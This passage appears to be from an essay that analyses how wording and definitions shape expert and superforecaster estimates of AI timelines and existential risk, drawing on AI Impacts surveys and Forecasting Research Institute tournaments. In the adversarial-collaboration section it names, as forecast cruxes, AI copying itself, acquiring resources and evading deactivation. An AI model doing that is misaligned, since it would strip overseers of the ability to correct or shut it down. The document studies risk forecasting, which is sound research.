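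The occupation version also comes last in a series of questions. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too. People who have just thought about such a job will probably give a late date for all jobs. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common choice, so many respondents seem to have pictured work close to their own.

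In the paper's preprint, which has the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more explanations. "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does. Respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace their workers, despite being told to consider only feasibility. This second mistake is evidently easy to make, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also makes it, describing full automation of labor as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

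The format of the question had a large effect even when the definition was the same. Half the respondents were given probabilities and supplied years ("By when is there a 50 percent chance?"). The other half were given years and supplied probabilities ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). For the task definition, the estimated time until a 50 percent chance was 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second. This gap can't be due to the format changing what respondents meant by "machine intelligence."

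Similar researchers gave different answers to two descriptions with almost the same meaning, so the 69-year gap isn't quite a definitional disagreement. Supplying definitions would not have closed it, because the questions already included them. The result suggests that many researchers had no settled forecast and formed one from whatever came to mind when they read the question.

The gap can still create false disagreements in public. One commentator can cite 2047 and another 2116 as the date when experts expect human-level AI, both from the same survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyzes the data and finds that the task forecast, which gives the earlier date, has received far more coverage than the occupation forecast. It combines the two with equal weight and estimates a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance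 by 2103.

### Extinction in three wordings

For risk, the survey had three versions of one question, and each person saw only one of them. All three concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause this. The second replaces that cause with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeats the first and adds a limit of 100 years. Grace and colleagues give these results for 2023:

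| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The first two rows are incoherent if they describe the beliefs of one population. Every catastrophe that happens because people can't control an advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. The broader category also includes other catastrophes, such as a war in which commanders use AI weapons as intended. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but it received a higher median and a higher mean. The 2022 survey produced the same pattern, with means of 20.5 percent for the narrower event and 15.7 percent for the broader one.

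As with the dates, different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 points. Given the sample sizes and standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in how respondents were split. A more plausible explanation is that "inability to control" describes how the disaster would happen. People often find an event more likely when they can picture its cause, even though adding a detail can't make it more likely.

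The 100-year limit had surprisingly little effect. The median stayed at 5 percent, and the mean was lower by 1.8 points, or about a ninth, which could be chance. The occupation forecast reaches even odds only in 2116, close to the end of the 100 years. If respondents believed that forecast, and thought that only AI able to do every job could cause a catastrophe, the limit could have removed almost half of the risk. Either they were worried about AI that arrives much sooner, or they didn't base their risk estimates on a date at all.

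All respondents answered a fourth question. They assumed that high-level machine intelligence, under the task definition, would exist at some point, and divided 100 percent probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent for the worst category.

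That mean is well below the 14 to 19 percent in the table, although largely the same people answered both kinds of question. Respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, which may have left less for the worst one. Some may also have counted disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". That would be a real difference in what people meant by "bad", but not in what they meant by "intelligence".

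### Wording and the spread between people

The changes in wording had small effects compared with the differences between people. In the table, the highest and lowest means are 5 points apart, while the standard deviation within each group is 22 to 26 points. By these figures, the choice of wording accounts for about 0.6 percent of the total variance, a standard measure of spread, and the rest comes from differences between people who read the same question.

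The question about long-run impact is more relevant to definitions of intelligence, because all respondents read the same description of the AI and had to assume that it would exist. This should have removed disagreement about whether such AI will arrive and much of the confusion about what "human-level" means. Even so, 42 percent of respondents gave the worst outcomes less than a 5 percent chance, while about 10 percent gave them at least a 25 percent chance. Most respondents (64 percent) gave some probability to both the best and the worst category.

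Definitions may explain more than 0.6 percent of the disagreement, because the three extinction questions vary the cause and the deadline but don't specify how capable the AI is. Two people could read "future AI advances" and picture very different machines. The task definition specifies capability but not whether the machine is a tool or an agent. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that it was unclear about the hypothetical AI's capabilities and about how it would cause extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes several such objections.

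Respondents may not have realized how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, 44 percent answered "not much" and only 10 percent "a lot". Yet in the reanalysis that combines both definitions, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 percent.

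Other changes to a question can have much larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two formats. One format gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer as "1 in X". Estimates in this format were lower by a factor of nearly a million. If the format affected AI researchers' answers as much, their median of 5 percent would mean very little.

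AI Impacts doubts that they would. Someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so have presumably encountered other tiny probabilities, also give somewhat higher estimates than those who haven't. These are reasonable replies, but asking some AI researchers in the "1 in X" format would settle the question better.

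### The experiment that is missing

Grace and colleagues varied the definition of human-level AI when they asked about dates, but not when they asked about risk. The impact question used the task definition for everybody, and the extinction questions didn't include a definition of capability. The surveys therefore can't show how much a risk estimate depends on what someone means by AGI or superintelligence. The definition might matter quite a lot, since superforecasters who reviewed one argument for AI risk gave different answers for two capability thresholds.

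A direct test would need only a small change to the impact question: half the respondents would assume that machines can do every task, and the other half that they can do every occupation. A more ambitious version would compare Bostrom's superintelligence with OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, or a tool with an agent of equal ability. With about 1,300 people in each half and the same spread of answers as in the extinction questions, researchers could expect to detect a difference of around 2.5 points between the means. If the means barely differed, that would count against the idea that the definition by itself changes people's estimates. To test whether a shared definition reduces disagreement, researchers would also need to compare the spread of answers with that of a group given no definition.

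The existing data allow a weaker test. AI Impacts has published the anonymized responses, and the extinction question came at the end of the survey. Anyone could compare the extinction estimates of respondents who had estimated when every task would be automated with those of respondents who had estimated when every occupation would be. This would show whether thinking about one definition affects a later answer about risk, but not whether people already hold different definitions.

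### Who answered

Since 85 percent of the people invited didn't respond, the 5 percent median might reflect who chose to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined. He objected that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers that ask her to do more work. She suspected that the respondents were more junior as a result.

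Mitchell was right about that, since people with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. But this seems to have made little difference to the results. Grace and colleagues found that 59 percent of the well-cited researchers who responded gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48 percent, among respondents with at least 20 years in their field.

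Grace and colleagues also tried to limit self-selection by people worried about AI. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered every participant $50. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent. These respondents probably did not take the survey because of an existing worry about AI.

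That last comparison doesn't rule out the opposite bias, in which researchers who find the subject ridiculous stayed away. From a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts guesses that people who decline because of their opinions could make up about 10 percent of non-respondents, though it thinks the real share is probably smaller. Even if the share were 10 percent and all of these people would have answered zero, the median would stay at 5 percent, provided everyone else resembles the respondents. The missing skeptics would be 8.5 percent of the whole population, so the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is also 5 percent. The median would fall only if many more people declined because of their opinions than AI Impacts thinks, or if people who were too busy also worry less than respondents do.

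The comparison between wordings is more reliable than the median because respondents were randomly assigned to a wording. If the respondents were unusually worried about AI, all their dates might be too early and all their risk estimates too high, but that alone would not make one half expect full automation 69 years later than the other half.

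## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: a large gap under shared wording

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast the risks from threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, argued about their forecasts in teams, and revised them. Survey respondents, by contrast, usually spend a minute or two on each question and never hear anyone else's reasons. Some of the tournament's participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, on other threats such as nuclear weapons, or on existential risk in general.

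Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those numbers are probably swapped, since Hadshar says in the same write-up that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

The tournament had four stages, in which forecasters worked with their teams to improve their numbers and written reasons. The institute paid for accuracy and gave prizes for good written arguments. Accuracy is hard to reward when a question runs to 2100, and a correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which each person also predicted the other experts' and superforecasters' answers and scored well by coming close. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to produce a consensus,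 but they didn't.

### The same outcome, very different medians

The catastrophe question concerned AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humans within a five-year period. The extinction question concerned AI wiping out humanity or reducing the population below 5,000. Neither outcome depends on what "intelligence", "AGI" or "superintelligence" means, so two forecasters who disagreed about whether a machine was intelligent could still agree on how many people it had killed. The word "intelligence" appears only in "artificial intelligence", the name of the cause.

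Hadshar reports these medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by 2100 is eight times as high. Within each group, the median for catastrophe is four to six times the median for extinction, so the choice of outcome affects the figure nearly as much as the choice of group. If an expert said 3 percent, meaning extinction, and a superforecaster said 2.13 percent, meaning catastrophe, they would seem to agree.

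The gap narrows at later dates. The experts' median probability is 200 times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2030, 37 times for extinction by 2050 and 8 times for extinction by 2100. Two groups that expected the same events at different times would show this pattern, because the probabilities of the group expecting them later would gradually catch up. But the superforecasters' median is still far lower after 78 years. The early ratios probably don't mean much, because few people can tell one chance in a million from one in a hundred thousand.

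What counts as AI causing a death may still be ambiguous. One team discussed armed forces trusting AI too much when planning for nuclear war. A forecaster who counts such a war as an AI catastrophe will give a higher AI estimate than one who counts it only as a nuclear catastrophe. But this can't account for the whole gap. The superforecasters' median for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 4 percent, and adding all of it to their AI figure gives about 6 percent, half of what the experts gave for AI alone.

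The teams' written arguments suggest other sources of disagreement. Forecasters disputed whether advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have any reason to kill people, how it could physically do so, and whether governments would regulate it well. Skeptics pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes may number about ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction. Others answered that a superhuman machine might invent weapons nobody has thought of, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

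One of these arguments depends on the meaning of "intelligence". A team wrote that creating a new pathogen would take a great deal of knowledge, "which is separate from intelligence", and many laboratory experiments. Legg and Hutter would presumably count the ability to get that knowledge as part of intelligence. But the disagreement would remain even if nobody used the word, because some people think a machine could design a deadly pathogen largely by reasoning, while others think it would need years of laboratory work.

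The argument about remote tribes doesn't apply to a permanent loss of human control that most people survive. The tournament had no question about that outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a wider range of outcomes in a 2023 follow-up study.

The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

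### Little movement after months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They say this would be puzzling if forecasters weighed evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their existing views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

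Over the tournament, superforecasters moved closer together on the date of advanced AI, while AI experts moved further apart. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023) reports that the standard deviation of answers to one question fell by 38 percent among superforecasters and rose by 35 percent among AI experts. On a second question, about when AGI would exist, it fell by 42 percent among superforecasters and roughly tripled among AI experts. Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person changing their answer could have produced much of the increase. Still, the experts' answers were further apart after months of discussing the same questions.

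Individual views on risk varied far more than the medians suggest. A shared definition of AGI would not have settled the disagreement between one participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22 percent, and another, on a different team, who held that an existential catastrophe couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world.

Within both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower risk estimates. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure had a median of 3 percent for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24 percent for extinction, close to the superforecasters' estimates. These medians come from only five people, so they are weak evidence. It is also unclear whether people who are good at predicting others' opinions are better at predicting the future. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting the answers of other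 superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts with each other.

### Assuming that AGI arrives

To avoid a dispute over the definition of AGI, the tournament had forecasters predict whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. This let forecasters with different definitions predict the same event. Superforecasters gave it a 1 percent chance by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and 74.8 percent by 2100. The five AI experts who answered gave 9, 46 and 87 percent. The two groups gave similar probabilities for AGI by 2100, but their median probabilities of extinction by then differed by a factor of eight.

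A second question used tests instead of a judge. Participants estimated when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts.

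After the tournament, the institute asked many of the same people about AGI defined a third way, as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor or that transform the world to a comparable degree. Superforecasters gave this only a 13 percent chance by 2070, lower than the chance they had given Bostrom's announcement by 2050. As in the AI Impacts surveys, forecasts of "AGI" changed drastically with the wording. Some forecasts were also incoherent, since superforecasters gave a 3.8 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year by 2070, but a 3 percent chance by 2100.

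The later survey also asked people to assume AGI had arrived by 2070 and estimate the probability of extinction. A separate version replaced the arrival of AGI with a year of 15 percent growth, which the institute called transformative AI.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
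| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The first row comes from the tournament and includes only people who also took the later survey. The other rows allow a rough calculation with the formula that separates the chance of AGI from the danger if it arrives. AI experts gave AGI by 2070 a 20 percent chance.

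Superforecasters: 0.13 × 1% = 0.13%

AI experts: 0.20 × 6% = 1.2%

The second result is about nine times the first, surprisingly close to the gap in the unconditional estimates. Differing expectations about whether AGI will arrive contribute a factor of 1.5, and differing expectations about what happens afterwards contribute a factor of 6. Most of the gap therefore remains when both groups assume AGI under one definition. Medians don't strictly multiply like this, but the difference between the two factors is large enough that the conclusion probably holds.

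The ratio of 2.3 by 2200 could support the view that the dispute is about timing, if superforecasters expect a long delay between AGI and any disaster, but it may also understate the disagreement over AI. Hadshar treats these answers as estimates of AI risk, while the survey question asked for "the probability of human extinction" without naming a cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1 percent, the same figure they gave after assuming AGI. Some of them may therefore have been reporting their general estimate of extinction, in which case the real gap over AI is larger than the table suggests.

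The choice of threshold did affect the experts' estimates. They gave extinction by 2100 a 6 percent chance after AGI and 3 percent after transformative AI, although they thought transformative AI was less likely to arrive. A higher capability threshold would normally mean more danger. A possible reason is that a year of 15 percent growth suggests a booming economy with people still in it, while cheap machines that replace all workers suggest a less hopeful future. Changing the condition made a twofold difference, which is smaller than the sixfold gap between the groups under the AGI condition.

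### Did the forecasters take it seriously?

Several participants complained in comments under Hadshar's write-up that the debate was poor. One estimated that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Another remembered people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and someone who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever be born.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the first couple of weeks of discussion were moderately useful and the remaining months mostly a waste. The organizers encouraged people to spread their attention widely across the tournament's 59 questions, but McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on when AGI becomes dangerous and how quickly it might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely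 enough to see why it might not be. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from disagreement over how powerful AI would become.

These complaints seriously weaken the inference that good arguments fail to change minds, because the tournament can't show this if many people never engaged with the arguments. It is still decent evidence about definitions, because reading what counts as a catastrophe takes only a minute, and a few absurd answers hardly affect a median. Forecasters who skipped the definitions are a bigger problem, and nobody knows how many did.

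The makeup of the groups may explain some of the gap. One commenter points out that 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The background material also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 percent. The commenter suspects that experts stayed close to that number while superforecasters were better at ignoring it. Both explanations concern whom people know and trust, so they could hold even if everyone understood the wording correctly.

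ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament closed. In May 2023, the institute asked a few forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers, and they mostly didn't.

### The first results

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the short-range questions. One was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The median AI expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given a result this early an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

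Experts were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. Experts seem to have expected faster technical progress in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

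The institute then checked whether forecasters' short-range accuracy correlated with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results so far don't favor either group's view of extinction risk.

They do suggest that superforecasters' dates for AI were too late, but correcting those dates would still leave much of the gap. If superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their own conditional answers imply that their estimate of extinction risk by 2100 would rise from 0.225 percent to about 1 percent. That is still half of the experts' estimate, which was not conditional on AGI arriving.

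### Pace and risk in the newer panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public all answer the same questions, as in the tournament. *Introducing LEAP* reports early results in which experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed.

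In spring 2026 the panel forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists. To qualify as AGI, a commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would reach this majority before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047. However, a footnote to the announcement describes AGI slightly differently, as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

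In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did. They no longer expect it later than the experts, though the new definition and new panel make it impossible to say how far either group has moved. The two groups have also moved closer on AI's likely effect on society by 2040, which panelists rate on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, experts went from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and superforecasters went from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the difference between them by about half. Events seem to have brought the groups closer together, which four months of argument in 2022 did not do.

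Even the panel's recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including some from this panel, of which Todd is a member. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In December 2024, the median respondent in a survey of more than a thousand AI researchers expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds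 of other important open problems.

The forecasting record is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a different set of forecasts and finds that the median was close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The clear miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 62 percent and AI scored 82 percent.

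The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) examines how much the pace of AI progress affects risk. It kept the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 10 percent of people dying within five years, and described a slow and a rapid scenario. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2 percent chance in the slow scenario and a 10 percent chance in the rapid one.

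That fivefold difference occurs within a single group and is almost as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022. Two people who quote 2 percent and 10 percent may only be picturing different machines, like the imaginary Ana and Ben. But if they disagree about how likely each world is, they have a substantive disagreement about timelines.

The institute's summary gives median forecasts of catastrophe only for experts, so it doesn't show whether their old gap with superforecasters has closed, as the gap in dates has. On smaller disasters, superforecasters gave a 70 percent chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent among experts. Panelists disagreed about whether such events would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

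They also disagreed about when to count a catastrophe as caused by AI. In the rapid world, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave a higher share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave a lower share treated the other dangers as large in their own right. An expert from each group could expect the same war, with the same weapons and death toll, and still record different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Part of their disagreement may well be about the meaning of "cause" rather than "intelligence".

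## The 2023 adversarial collaboration: agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on catastrophe

Forecasters can avoid some of this ambiguity about causes by agreeing on a rule in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute set such a rule in April and May 2023, when it brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI risk for an eight-week adversarial collaboration to work out why they disagreed. AI experts and superforecasters were still far apart after its much larger 2022 tournament, and critics suspected that many participants had never engaged with the other side's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the collaboration, and *Risk Analysis* later published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

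The institute chose 11 "skeptics" from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved the concerned participants. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. The two people on a call summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator present.

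All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, that for a million years kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below 1 million. If all humans chose to become digital, that would not count as a catastrophe. AI would count as the cause if more than 80 percent of a panel of researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022.

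The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. By the end, the most worried skeptic estimated 2 percent and the least worried concerned participant 2.4 percent, so the groups still didn't overlap.

Even this small convergence owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60 to 30 percent. The institute had also picked people for their extreme views, and such people tend to give somewhat milder answers the second time, whatever they have heard in between.

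Some adversarial collaborations have changed minds more than this one did. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated. But those scholars often had new studies to consider, whereas the 22 forecasters mostly had each other's arguments.

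Rosenberg and colleagues consider four explanations for the disagreement: the groups misunderstood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things later on, or they had different worldviews. They don't list a difference over definitions, but the evidence on all four is relevant to it.

### Could each side explain the other?

At the end of the project, participants wrote down the three arguments they thought were best on each side. Skeptics argued that many things would all have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. Concerned participants listed almost exactly the same arguments for the skeptical side. The skeptics identified the concerned side's arguments about as accurately, naming the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and the commercial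 pressure on developers to be careless.

Several skeptics argued that dangerous AI may well come, but not by 2100. This argument is missing from the main themes that Rosenberg and colleagues found in the concerned group's summaries, although timing turned out to be a large part of the disagreement.

Seven of the skeptics and six of the concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, though a few people complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main problem. They have good evidence that participants understood each other's arguments, but weaker evidence that they used individual words in the same way, because someone can repeat an opponent's argument accurately while attaching a different meaning to "intelligence".

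One participant in the concerned group, Stella (all the names are pseudonyms), wrote that a strong point for the skeptics was that arguments for AI risk use "vague, ambiguous concepts (like 'intelligence')". None of the skeptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote on their own best arguments made that complaint, so it probably wasn't the basis for their low estimates.

The word "sentience" caused more trouble. A skeptic called Flint thought that extinction would first require "super-sentient AIs", and another, Gus, called extinction a "sentience risk". Gus meant independence rather than feelings, and in adding that "you might just call it independent agency", applied Chalmers's test by replacing the disputed word. Gus doubted that current methods would produce a system with a will of its own. Ume, from the concerned group, thought that a clever combination of existing methods would be enough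 for superintelligence if computing power kept growing. Clarifying "sentience" didn't settle their disagreement, but made it easier to see that it was about what engineers can build.

### Measuring what would change a forecast

To test whether the groups disagreed about the near future, the organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For each crux, they estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. Simple arithmetic then gives the probability of catastrophe if it didn't happen.

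Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. Alice thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would raise her estimate to 28 percent if it did.

Risk if it doesn't: (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 = 0.157

Alice would therefore move to 28 percent or 15.7 percent. The *value of information* of a question measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. It uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. On this scale, a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent can matter more than a move from 15 to 18 percent. If a forecaster moves from q to p, and p is the better estimate, the expected improvement in the score is

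D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average improvement over the two possible answers. With logarithms to base 10, this gives:

0.35 × D(0.28, 0.20) + 0.65 × D(0.157, 0.20) = 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth about 0.217 to Alice, so the question about copying and shutdown is worth about 2 percent as much. That is fairly good by the project's standards. For the median concerned participant, the most informative question about 2030 was worth 2.4 percent as much as knowing the outcome, and for the median skeptic it was worth 1.15 percent as much.

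The *value of discrimination* applies the same idea to two people and measures how much closer they should expect their views to be once they know the answer. It can be negative, since some answers increase disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best crux, a more formal version of Alice's, was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory.

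Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, were the median pair on this question. Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Chance of a "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

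The calculation needs a single probability of a "yes", so Rosenberg and colleagues take the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives 22.2 percent.

Expected gap: 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

Rosenberg and colleagues put the remaining gap at 21.48 points. They found that disagreement measured by log score falls by 5.35 percent, and they reduced the original gap by the same percentage. By either method, the best question they could find removes only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

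A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, but they should expect to end up closer because "no" is more likely and would reassure Yael. So the crux would bring the two sides together mainly if nothing alarming happened for seven years.

Many popular questions were even less informative. The median participant in both groups would learn nothing about catastrophe from finding out whether the US economy grew by 4 percent a year or whether the government required testing of AI systems. The skeptics gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10 percent. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026, but the participants' answers imply that this should hardly change their risk estimates. The skeptics' median estimate was 0.12 percent if AI solved such a problem and 0.10 percent if it didn't,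 while the concerned group's was 20 percent and about 24 percent. Such a result might settle an argument about whether machines are intelligent, but the participants didn't think they would learn much about danger from it.

### Powerful AI by 2100, and four centuries of disagreement

The most direct evidence on definitions comes from a survey that one of the participants suggested. It defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. Under the survey's criterion, powerful AI would exist once more than 60 percent of a standing panel of economists agreed that AI had passed this threshold. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that this would happen by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent.

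This allows another calculation with the formula that separates the arrival of AI from the danger it poses. Suppose that AI can't cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 unless powerful AI exists. The final risk estimates then imply these probabilities of catastrophe if it does:

Skeptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 = 0.13%

Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 = 23%

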